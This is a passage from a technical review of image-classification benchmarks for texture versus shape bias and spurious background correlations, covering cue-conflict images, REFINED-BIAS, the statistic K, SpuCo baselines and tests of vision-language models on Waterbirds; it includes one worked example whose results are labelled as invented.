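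*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* had already raised a related problem in 2019, that stylised images are not independent of the networks they test, because the style transfer uses a network trained on ImageNet to define texture. It may therefore produce patterns that such networks recognise easily and people don't. VGG-16, a close relative of the network that made the images, had the lowest shape bias of the four standard networks in 2018. This would be expected if the textures suited it best, although other differences between the networks could also explain it.

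### Texture in the background

The style transfer also covered the white backgrounds of the shape photographs with texture. If an object fills a third of the image, two thirds of the texture is outside it. Burgert and colleagues argue that the textured background favours answers based on texture, because convolutional networks combine local evidence from the whole image.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 models on Tartaglini and colleagues' version of the images, which has texture only inside the object. Removing the background texture raised shape bias substantially and consistently, by about as much as training on stylised images did, even though the models were unchanged. Their score was corrected for shape accuracy, so their values are not directly comparable with those from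 2018.

They argue that masking the background doesn't change the object's shape, so it should not change a measure of how well a model represents shape. But masking also makes the outline easier to see, because the object no longer blends into a background with the same pattern, so part of the increase may come from recognising the shape better. Either way, the 2018 scores depended heavily on texture outside the object.

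### When one cue hides the other

The weights in style transfer set an overall balance between content and style, but they don't control how recognisable each cue is in a particular image. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard that is unrecognisable under an elephant-skin texture and a bear that is hard to see in a pattern of clocks.

They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. People named the shape correctly in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. Kim and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with each other, using Fleiss' kappa:

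$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P is the share of pairs of answers that agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used all 16 answers equally often, P_e would be 1/16, and these values would mean that two people agreed on the shape about 75% of the time and on the texture about 33% of the time.

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet showed the opposite pattern. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available as answers, their average accuracy was 4% for shape and 21% for texture. People and networks were tested on the same images, so an imbalance in the images can't by itself explain why they differ. Combined with the 2019 objection, it could explain the difference if the textures are clear to networks but obscure to people.

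The low human accuracy on texture also weakens the 2018 finding that people still favoured shape when told to ignore it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias* calculated from the same data that these people named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Many may have been unable to identify the texture. Kim and colleagues showed their participants three example pictures per class beforehand, which may be why they did better.

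Burgert and colleagues add that people in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking icons that showed each class's silhouette. When unsure, they may have picked the icon that looked most like the outline in the image. This is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the experiment on the same images with words on the buttons. Burgert and colleagues used words in their own study, but with different images.

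### What the ratio hides

A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises the shape in ten times as many images. Shape bias can also rise when a model gets worse at recognising textures without getting better at recognising shapes.

This happened in one of the experiments in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias*. It compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one whose main layers had learned to tell how far an image had been rotated, before a new final stage learned the ImageNet classes:

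| ResNet-50 | Names the shape | Names the texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to classify | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Trained on rotation first | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |

Shape bias rose by 10.4 points. If texture answers had stayed at 48.2%, it would have risen by only 0.9 points, to 22.8%.

This objection concerns how researchers report the results, not the images themselves. They can easily answer it by publishing both accuracies next to the ratio, as the 2019 paper did. The share of images in which the network named neither the shape nor the texture is also informative. It was 38% for the ordinary network, and the ratio leaves those images out.

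### Sixteen answers or a thousand

An ImageNet network classifies images into 1,000 classes, but the benchmark accepts only 16 broader categories. In Kim and colleagues' example, a network ranks "rabbit" first for an image, followed by "cat" and "dog". If only "cat" and "dog" are allowed, its answer becomes "cat", and the benchmark may count the cat as recognised even though the network ranked "rabbit" higher.

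Kim and colleagues report that restricting the answers raised average accuracy from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture. By these figures, the shape's share of the correct answers would rise from 16% to 40%. The values they list for individual networks show a much smaller effect:

| Network | Shape bias, 1,000 classes | Shape bias, 16 categories |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 1.9% | 6.2% |
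| VGG-16 | 9.9% | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 22.2% |
| Inception v3 | 55.8% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 90.3% | 73.8% |

Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to make the network fail. Across the 14 convolutional networks with ordinary training, the average shape bias is 17% with 1,000 classes and 19% with 16 categories. The first average is consistent with the reported accuracies of 4% and 21%, but the second isn't consistent with the reported 20% and 30%. Kim and colleagues may have averaged the restricted accuracies over a different set of models. Restricting the answers to 16 categories seems to inflate the accuracies much more than it changes the shape bias, except for unusual networks like the one in the last row.

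Restricting the network to 16 categories is necessary for a fair comparison with the people in the 2018 experiment, who chose among the same 16. The full set of classes is better for measuring how well a network recognises a cue.

### REFINED-BIAS: one cue per image

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, does not combine the cues at all. It has 20 classes. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as clocks, hourglasses and iPods, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and dishrags. With 300 source photographs per class, it contains 6,000 images, made in two ways:

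- **Shape images.** A segmentation model isolates the object. The program blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black.
- **Texture images.** The program cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, so that they contain none of its outline, and rearranges them to fill an image.

People then removed images with faulty masks or unclear cues. Repeating the main tests without this step led to the same conclusions.

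The measure uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. If r_i is this rank for image i, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

For four images with ranks 1, 2, 10 and 100, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01)/4, or 0.40, while accuracy is 25%. Kim and colleagues calculate one sensitivity for shape and one for texture, and also report shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

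Both people and networks recognised these images better than the stylised ones. The convolutional networks averaged 46% accuracy on shape and 63% on texture. The 66 human participants scored 99% and 87%, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. ResNet-50 had sensitivities of 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so its shape preference was about 50%. BagNet-9 scored 0.05 and 0.72, as expected for a network that sees only 9-pixel patches.

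The separate scores can show when the ratio is misleading. Compared with ordinary training, strong adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%. But on REFINED-BIAS, it lowered the network's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.43 and its texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.50. The network had apparently lost some of its ability to use texture without getting better at using shape. However, such networks may have particular trouble with thin white lines on black. If so, the drawings would underestimate how well they recognise shapes in photographs.

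REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape and texture images come from different classes, so a shape preference of 50% means that ResNet-50 recognised the outlines of clocks and hourglasses about as well as patches of cheetah and strawberry. Harder outlines would have given a lower figure. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive classes, several kinds of training no longer had a significant effect on shape preference. They take this as a reason to choose distinctive classes, but it also shows how much the result depends on which classes are chosen.

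These images also never put shape and texture in conflict, so they measure what a network can recognise rather than which cue it follows. Kim and colleagues argue that measuring preference with pure cues is more reliable, because a failure to recognise one of two competing cues can't distort the result. But a network that recognises both cues equally well when they appear alone might still follow texture when they conflict, which is what the 2018 images were meant to test.

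The main validation of REFINED-BIAS is partly circular. Kim and colleagues sorted 31 specially trained ResNet-50 networks into five groups and predicted that four kinds of training would raise shape preference, while adversarial training would not. Results from REFINED-BIAS matched all five predictions, while results from the cue-conflict images matched only one. But the predictions assume that each kind of training works as intended, and researchers disagree about whether training on stylised images improves the use of shape. Two of the groups also contain only three networks each.

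### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts in another way, by removing one cue from ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the tiles, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

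They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
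| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like reliance on texture in the 2018 experiment. The newer training more than doubled the share of accuracy it kept when local shape was disrupted, so this dependence isn't fixed by the network's design.

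The comparison is uneven, though, because the two alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each signal was left, using fine detail and local contrast for texture and the match between edges for shape. By these measures, the bilateral filter removed 48% of the texture signal, and ResNet-50 lost 20.5% of its accuracy. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid removed 82% of the shape signal, and the model lost 72.4% of its accuracy. If losses were proportional to the amount removed, shape would matter about twice as much as texture, not three and a half times as much. They are probably not proportional, so this calculation only shows how far unequal strength could distort the comparison.

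The 18% figure is also hard to interpret. The shape measures compare edges at the same positions before and after shuffling, so moving a tile lowers the score even though its contents are intact. In a 224-pixel image, each tile of a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, slightly wider than the patches BagNet-33 uses, so small parts of the object can survive in one piece. Shuffling mostly destroys contours longer than a tile, so "local shape" may not be the best name for what ResNet-50 lost.

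Shuffling also adds straight edges between the tiles. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones, using 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids. With the 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy when only the lines were added and 7% when the tiles were shuffled, so the lines alone caused about half as much loss as shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines and 35% with shuffling. ResNet-50's sensitivity to grid lines may explain some of the difference between the two networks in the main test, although the lines also interrupt a few real contours.

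The choice of photographs probably made the loss from reduced texture look smaller. Burgert and colleagues mostly used images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so removing some of the evidence may not change its answer. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. The loss from reduced texture was nearly twice as large as on the selected images, but disrupting local shape still lowered accuracy more in 88% of the classes.

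The same bilateral filter caused large losses in networks trained on satellite and aerial images, where fields and housing areas look much like textures. This is evidence against the filter simply being too weak. For most of the medical datasets, removing colour did the most harm. Burgert and colleagues therefore attribute reliance on shape, texture or colour to the data and the task as well as to the network.

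Kim and colleagues object that this method doesn't fully account for low-level texture, which is fair, since about half of the texture signal remains. Their other objection, that it still depends on ratios, seems weaker. Burgert and colleagues divide each accuracy by the same network's accuracy on unaltered images and report the loss for each cue separately, so a fall in texture recognition can't raise their score for shape.

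Finally, when Kim and colleagues applied the suppression test to their specially trained networks, it didn't show the expected shift towards shape. It even indicated a preference for texture in the group trained with stylised or similar images. This may be because the suppression test and REFINED-BIAS measure different things. Suppose a network can recognise a zebra from either its outline or its stripes. Removing either cue does little harm because the other remains, so the suppression test suggests that the network relies on neither. REFINED-BIAS would show that it can use both. For the same reason, ResNet-50's 80% shows only that it can often manage with less texture, not that it ignores texture in ordinary photographs.

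### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues built a test that a model can't solve from local texture. An image generator produces 16 square tiles that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The set has 72 such pairs, covering nine kinds of animal. A model's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%, and a network that gave the same answer to both arrangements would score zero.

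BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the lines where tiles meet don't reveal the answer to a network that sees only small patches. Two vision transformers had similar ImageNet accuracy, about 75% and 76%, but the one with ordinary training scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, scored 77.8%. DINOv2, another transformer, also scored high, but its score collapsed when Doshi and colleagues prevented its middle layers from combining information across distant parts of the image.

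Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the configural score. Across the 86 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each explains about 41% of the variation in the other. The configural score also better predicted how much a model relied on the object instead of the background in ImageNet-9 (a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias). These results suggest that a model can favour shape over texture when the two conflict without being good at combining an object's parts.

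With 72 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The generator was instructed to make paintings in black on grey. A model trained on a wide range of web images has probably seen more paintings than one trained only on ImageNet photographs, which could explain part of SigLIP's advantage. The anagrams also test only the arrangement of large parts, so a network could fail them and still recognise a car by the shape of its wheels.

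### How training images shape the preference

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias* found in 2019 that the standard practice of augmenting training images with random crops was an important cause of networks' preference for texture. These crops may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop often cuts off most of the object's outline but still contains plenty of fur or bark, which makes texture a more dependable cue than shape.

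These results are for ResNet-50. The last three rows add changes to the standard training one after another:

| Training | Names the shape | Names the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops instead | 16.3% | 41.1% | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Colour changes, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
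| Also crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also more frequent changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the higher ratio does reflect better use of shape, since the share of images the network assigned to the shape's class more than tripled. This required no stylised images, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 5.5 points. The training objective mattered less than the images. A network trained without class labels by SimCLR, which relies on strong augmentation, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for one trained with labels and the same augmentation.

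The same paper showed that a preference for texture doesn't mean that a network has discarded shape. Simple classifiers were trained on the internal features of ordinary ImageNet networks to identify either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image. Using ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, they identified the shape in 66.2% of images and the texture in 80.9%. For AlexNet, shape was easier to identify, at 77.9% compared with 65.6%. The features contained shape information, but the final classification made little use of it. These networks are now old, and Burgert and colleagues' results for newer training suggest that augmentation is still part of the explanation, although newer training also differs in other ways.

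### What a shape-bias score still shows

A shape bias of 22% isn't enough evidence that ResNet-50 relies mainly on texture in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture indicate the same class and the object's texture doesn't cover the background. Burgert and colleagues' results make that claim doubtful, though their tests don't show how much texture contributes.

The difference between people and networks on the original images is real, but its size depends on how the images were made and how people gave their answers. Comparing two versions of the same network is safer because both are tested on the same flawed images. The network has become more likely to follow shape in this kind of conflict if it gives more shape answers, as happened with stronger augmentation, but not if it only gives fewer texture answers.

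The score also doesn't reliably show which network is better. Kim and colleagues found that among ResNet-50 networks trained differently, those with a stronger texture bias on the cue-conflict images had higher ImageNet accuracy. Among different architectures trained similarly, those with a stronger shape bias were more accurate. Both patterns can hold because changing the training is a different intervention from changing the architecture, although Kim and colleagues treat them as a contradiction. A rise in shape bias therefore doesn't predict a rise in accuracy unless one knows whether the training or the architecture changed.

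Researchers who still use the cue-conflict images can avoid several of these problems with little extra work. They can report how often the model predicts the shape's class, the texture's class or neither, repeat the test with texture only inside the object, and use the 80 same-class images as controls.

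## Testing the finished benchmark

A benchmark with the intended number of images in every group can still be useless if the cue is too hard to see, the objects are hidden, or chance decides which mitigation method ranks first. Five checks find most of these faults before anyone compares methods.

### Five checks on an invented benchmark

Suppose a designer pastes cups and bowls onto photographs of kitchens and gardens, with 2,000 training images per class. At p = 0.95, 1,900 cups are in kitchens and 1,900 bowls are in gardens. The test set has 400 images in each of the four groups. All results for this benchmark are invented.

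The first check uses a model that sees only the cue. The designer covers each object with a rectangle of repeated background and trains a network on these images at p = 0.95 to predict the hidden object. It scores 94% on test images that keep the correlation and 50% on balanced ones. The cue isn't too hard to learn, since 94% is close to the 95% that a model would get by identifying every background correctly. Accuracy on the balanced images is at chance, so the covered images don't still reveal the object, for example through the size of the rectangle.

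Bell and colleagues deliberately built a dataset whose cue is unusable. The classes are animals and plants, the cue is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, and the group sizes match those of Waterbirds. A simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could not tell the two continents apart better than chance, so a network can hardly exploit the correlation even though it is present in the group counts.

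The designer next trains a network on images of the cups and bowls on plain grey, so that the object is the only cue. The network reaches 93% accuracy on both classes, which shows that the task can be solved without the background and gives a rough ceiling for mitigation methods. If it had reached only 70%, a method with 68% accuracy in the worst group would look poor even though it had almost no room to improve.

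For the third check, the designer runs standard training at several values of p, always with 4,000 images. The fourth is to split each result by group:

| p (invented results) | Cups in kitchens | Cups in gardens | Bowls in gardens | Bowls in kitchens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% | 79% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 85% | 94% | 71% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 70% | 97% | 52% | 79% |
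| 1 | 99% | 31% | 99% | 15% | 61% |

As p rises, accuracy goes up in the two matching groups and down in the other two. The test images are the same in every row, so their difficulty can't explain the trend. If accuracy had stayed level, the network would not have been using the background, even if it scored low in some group.

In the row for p = 0.5, the background carries no information about the class, yet bowls in kitchens score 13 points lower than bowls in gardens, which reveals a fault in the benchmark. At p = 0.95 the difference is 45 points, so only about 32 of them come from the correlation. A designer who had trained only at p = 0.95 would have attributed all 45 points to the correlation.

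The average of 88% doesn't show this. Pooling can also mislead on a larger scale. On benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on unfamiliar data too, and many researchers take this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can arise merely from averaging over dissimilar test images.

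Finally, people name the objects in 100 images from each group. They get 96% or 97% right in three groups but only 84% for bowls in kitchens. The network recognised bowls well on grey backgrounds, so the problem is how the bowls and kitchens combine. The designer finds white bowls on white worktops among the errors, replaces those kitchens and repeats the training at p = 0.5.

The human check comes last because the group results show where to look. It can also expose wrong labels if the viewers know the subject. For example, Wang and colleagues used a species list that puts two species of towhee in opposite classes, which a birdwatcher would soon have noticed.

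### How much of a score is chance

If a model's true accuracy in a group is a, its measured accuracy on n test images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

*ExMap* (2024) lists 2,255 land birds and 642 water birds on each background in the Waterbirds test set. At 75% accuracy, the standard error for a group of 642 images is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 642), or 1.7 percentage points, so a measured 75% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 71.6% to 78.4%. For a group of 2,255 images, the standard error would be 0.9 points.

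These errors matter because many mitigation methods score close together. Joshi and colleagues reran a dozen training procedures on Waterbirds with pretrained networks, and the three best had worst-group accuracies of 92.7%, 91.6% and 90.6%. If the worst group was one with 642 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the difference between any two has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Another sample of birds could easily have put the three in a different order. But the 12.6-point gap between the best method and the best version of standard training is far too large to be due to chance.

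Papers usually print a spread next to each score, but it only measures variation between training runs. For the method that reached 90.6%, the spread was 0.4 points over three runs. All three runs used the same 642 test birds, so the spread doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on so few.

Comparing two methods image by image measures the difference between them more precisely than comparing their total scores. Suppose two methods with accuracies near 85% disagree on 60 of the 642 images, and the first is right on 36 of these and the second on 24. The first is ahead by 12 images, or 1.9 points. The standard error of this difference is 2.0 points if the two scores are treated as independent, but only 1.2 points if just the disagreements are counted, because images that both methods get right or wrong no longer add noise. Even with the smaller error, a lead of 1.9 points is not firm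 evidence that the first method is better.

A group would need about 7,200 images to measure a difference between two independent scores near 90% to within half a point. A designer can reach that number by pasting each bird onto ten backgrounds, but this gives less precision than 7,200 different birds would. If a puffin is hard to identify because its head is turned away, it stays hard to identify in all ten pictures.

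### Three criteria

The five checks test only whether a benchmark contains the intended shortcut. Bell and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether a benchmark is useful for choosing between mitigation methods, and applied them with 22 training methods, including standard training.

- **Standard training must fail on some groups.** They measure how much its accuracy varies between groups, as a standard deviation. If it does equally well everywhere, there is nothing to mitigate.
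- **Methods must get different scores.** The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Similar benchmarks must rank methods alike.** For every pair of benchmarks, they compute the correlation between the methods' scores on one and on the other. It should be high for similar benchmarks and fall as they become less alike.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in the second criterion, which is that all methods might score alike because none of them works. One unusually bad method can also greatly increase the standard deviation, and part of the standard deviation is sampling error. With a standard error of 1.5 points per score, a spread of 2 points across methods could be mostly chance, but a spread of 5 could not.

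The third criterion requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues wanted one that depends on how easily a network can learn the cue and the class, as well as on how often they occur together. The mutual information between cue and class is not enough because it is calculated only from the table of counts, so replacing every background in Waterbirds with noise would leave it unchanged.

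### The statistic K

They train the same network twice. One version gets standard training. The other gets reweighted training, in which each image counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group:

$$w_i = \frac{N}{N_{g(i)}}$$

N is the number of training images and N_g(i) is the number in the group of image i. In Waterbirds, a water bird on land has a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a land bird on land has a weight of 4,795/3,498, or about 1.4. K then compares the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

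$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{images, reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{images, standard network})}$$

Suppose that, for a picture of a water bird in a forest, the reweighted network gives "water bird" a probability of 0.75 and the standard network gives it 0.25. Then K is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. K is 0 when both networks give the same probability and negative when reweighting makes the correct answer less likely.

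The printed formula uses the joint probability of all the labels in the group. For 642 images like the one in the example, that would multiply 642 ratios of 3, and K would be 642 × 1.10, or about 705. Bell and colleagues report values from −0.47 to 2.39, so they almost certainly averaged over images, although they don't mention this in the paper. Anyone who computes K for a new dataset has to do the same, or the result will grow with the size of the group.

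Read as an average, the published K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that reweighting multiplies the probability of the correct label in the worst group by a geometric mean of e^1.32, or about 3.7. A few images can dominate this average. Suppose the two networks agree on nine images, but on the tenth the standard network gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 and the reweighted one gives it 0.5. The tenth image contributes ln 500 ≈ 6.2 and the others contribute zero, so K for all ten is 0.62. K is therefore higher when the standard network is very confident in its mistakes than when it makes the same mistakes with less confidence.

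Bell and colleagues tested K on altered versions of existing datasets, where they knew which way it ought to move:

| Change | Effect on K |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlation (Waterbirds and CelebA) | Rises |
| More noise on the background | Falls |
| More noise on the bird | Rises |
| Plain grey background | About as low as with a background of pure noise |
| Wrong cue labels for some images | Detects the correlation less well |

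The grey background was there because a large network can memorise individual noise patterns and might use them in unforeseen ways. When Bell and colleagues removed the correlation first, noise on the background had no such effect on K, as expected. The birds' outlines stayed visible through the noise, so even the strongest setting did not completely remove the core feature.

K was also robust to changes in the procedure. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values across all the datasets (a correlation of 0.97), and other learning rates and batch sizes gave correlations above 0.9. However, computing K still requires a cue label for every training image.

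### How the planted datasets scored

These are the results for the planted datasets and two comparisons. The agreement column shows how much the correlation between two benchmarks' scores falls per unit of difference in K, so higher is better.

| Dataset | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement | Best worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | 87.0% |
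| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | 90.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | 71.1% |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | 91.8% |
| ImageNet-9, unaltered | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 78.2% |

Waterbirds and Citybirds came out best on the third criterion, partly because each counts toward the other's score. They share their birds and group sizes and differ only in the scenes, which in Citybirds are city streets and farmland, so they were bound to have a similar K and rank methods in similar ways. Each benchmark is compared with fewer than ten others, so a single pair can change the result noticeably.

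The two bird datasets differ more clearly in the spread between methods, which is twice as large on Citybirds as on Waterbirds, even though the best result is also better on Citybirds. With the same number of test images in each group, comparisons between methods should therefore be more reliable on Citybirds.

Colored MNIST has by far the widest spreads but a lower K than the bird datasets. Label noise may explain the lower K. If this version keeps the usual 25% of flipped labels, a network that classifies by shape can't be confident about any image, which limits how much reweighting can raise the probability of the given label. The best method's accuracy of 71.1% would then be within four points of the 75% maximum possible from shape alone.

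ImageNet-9 failed all three criteria, but this result doesn't show that Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand are worthless, because Bell and colleagues tested only the original photographs. The version they used had no background labels, so methods that need groups had to use the nine classes, which don't identify a fish on a road as an exception. The pasted variants were designed to supply that information.

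The criteria have no stated cut-off for passing, so the figures are more informative than the pass or fail verdicts. Bell and colleagues count the animals and plants as passing the second criterion, with a spread of 3.0 between methods, and ImageNet-9 as failing it, with a spread of 2.2.

### When benchmarks disagree

Disagreement between benchmarks in published scores prompted this work. DFR (deep feature reweighting) came first on Waterbirds but second-last on NICO++, a set of ordinary photographs. Across all methods, the scores on these two datasets were negatively correlated. Even the scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

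Methods averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with a standard deviation across methods of about 6 points on both, so scores on neither dataset were too close to the maximum to rank the methods.

The way DFR works suggests a better explanation. It takes a network with standard training and retrains only the last layer on data with equal groups. This succeeds if the network has already learned to recognise birds but gives the background too much weight. On NICO++, K is −0.47, so reweighting the groups made the correct labels less likely. The main difficulty there is probably recognising the objects at all, which retraining the last layer can do little to fix.

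The top-ranked method can change even when a comparison is repeated on the same dataset. Bell and colleagues followed the same procedure as the published comparison, trying 16 random settings per method and running the best setting three more times. In their runs on Waterbirds, LISA, which blends selected pairs of training images, came first with 87.0%.

They recommend that people with their own dataset compute its K and use whichever method does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets against two alternatives, choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over all valid ones. Their choice was at least as good as both alternatives on five datasets. The advantage was small in most of these, such as 0.2 points on CelebA and 1.9 points on Waterbirds over the method with the best overall average. On another dataset, of cats and dogs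 photographed indoors or outdoors, the recommended method scored 7.7 points lower than the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks. The idea is sensible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

### How well standard training does

Joshi and colleagues released SpuCo, a software package that runs many mitigation methods under the same conditions, together with SpuCoMNIST. Its most awkward finding for the field concerns the baseline. On Waterbirds, they got these worst-group accuracies from standard training with a pretrained network:

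| Standard training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| As often reported before | 60.0% |
| Rerun without augmentation or early stopping | 65.7% |
| With augmentation | 74.9% |
| With augmentation and early stopping | 80.1% |

In the same tests, group DRO reached 85.7%, which is 5.6 points above the best baseline and about 26 points above the often-quoted baseline of 60.0%. Drawing equal numbers of images from every group in each training batch did better, at 88.1%, and is much easier to do.

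The 80.1% is a fair baseline only for methods that also use cue labels to choose their settings, because Joshi and colleagues used those labels to stop training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. A later version of the paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), also stresses careful tuning and looks for more efficient ways to do it.

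Tuning doesn't always close the gap between standard training and specialised methods. *Spawrious* used the tuning procedure of an earlier study, which had found hardly any difference between the two on seven other image collections. On its generated dog images, standard training came last, 7.3 points behind the best method on average. But three years later, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reported that on the same dataset, standard training beat group DRO in all three many-to-many designs, by 3 to 4 points, and beat DFR in four of the six designs. No training image in the many-to-many designs breaks the correlation, so methods that rely on such exceptions have none to learn from.

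SpuCo also criticizes Waterbirds because every method starts from a network trained on ImageNet. When Joshi and colleagues started from random weights instead, no method got more than 52% in the worst group, where guessing gives 50%. The training set is evidently too small for a network to learn to distinguish the two kinds of bird. Scores on Waterbirds therefore mostly measure how well a method uses features the network had already learned from ImageNet. An object-only test from random weights would have revealed this limit when the dataset was new.

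SpuCoAnimals, built as a more demanding replacement, contains ImageNet photographs of land birds, water birds, small dogs and big dogs. They were selected so that 20 times as many show the animal's usual background as the other one. Small dogs, for example, are mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. A ResNet-18 with standard training from random weights recognised 79% to 90% of the animals in the matching groups but only 8% to 33% in the minority groups. The best method, equal groups with augmentation, reached 49.1% in the worst group.

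The images in SpuCoAnimals have no seams or halos because nothing is pasted, but the designer has less control in other ways. CLIP assigned the background labels by matching each photograph to captions such as "lake background". It may have chosen "lake" partly because the picture contained a duck. The group labels would then be least reliable for the images that matter most, the exceptions in which an animal appears against an unusual background for its class. The low scores also lack a comparison at p = 0.5. With only 500 exceptions per class, there are too few images to build a balanced training set of the same size, so nobody knows what accuracy to expect when the background is uninformative.

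### Models that never saw the planted correlation

Everything so far applies to models that researchers train on the planted data. They usually test large vision-language models without this training, so any link such a model makes between water and water birds comes from its original training data.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpurLens* that Waterbirds suits these models poorly for this reason, and also because the pictures' artificial look might cause errors. They still tested three models on it. Each question first listed the seabirds and waterfowl that define the class, then asked whether the picture showed a water bird. The last column, calculated from their results, is the average for the two matching groups minus the average for the other two.

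| Model | Water birds on water | Water birds on land | Land birds on water | Land birds on land | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% | 23.2 |

For the ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues trained on the planted images, this difference is 24.9 points. So the background affected models that had never seen the planted correlation about as much as it affected a network trained on it.

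The artificial look of the pictures can explain only part of the lower accuracy in the mismatched groups. All four groups have pasted birds, so pasting should lower accuracy in the matching groups too, but Qwen2-VL scored about 95% there. The mislabelled towhees and meadowlarks also appear on both backgrounds, so they should affect the matching groups as well. Seams could still be more visible in the mismatched groups, and a bird in an impossible place may confuse even a model that uses no shortcut. Replacing one lake with another, as in the sham edits described earlier, would help separate these effects.

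A single column can be misleading. The forest background alone does not explain LLaVA's 13.2%, because the model also missed four in ten water birds on water. It answered "yes" too rarely in general. Comparing both classes on both backgrounds cancels much of that bias.

All three models are small and no longer recent. In June 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reported results for newer ones, again without any training on the benchmark:

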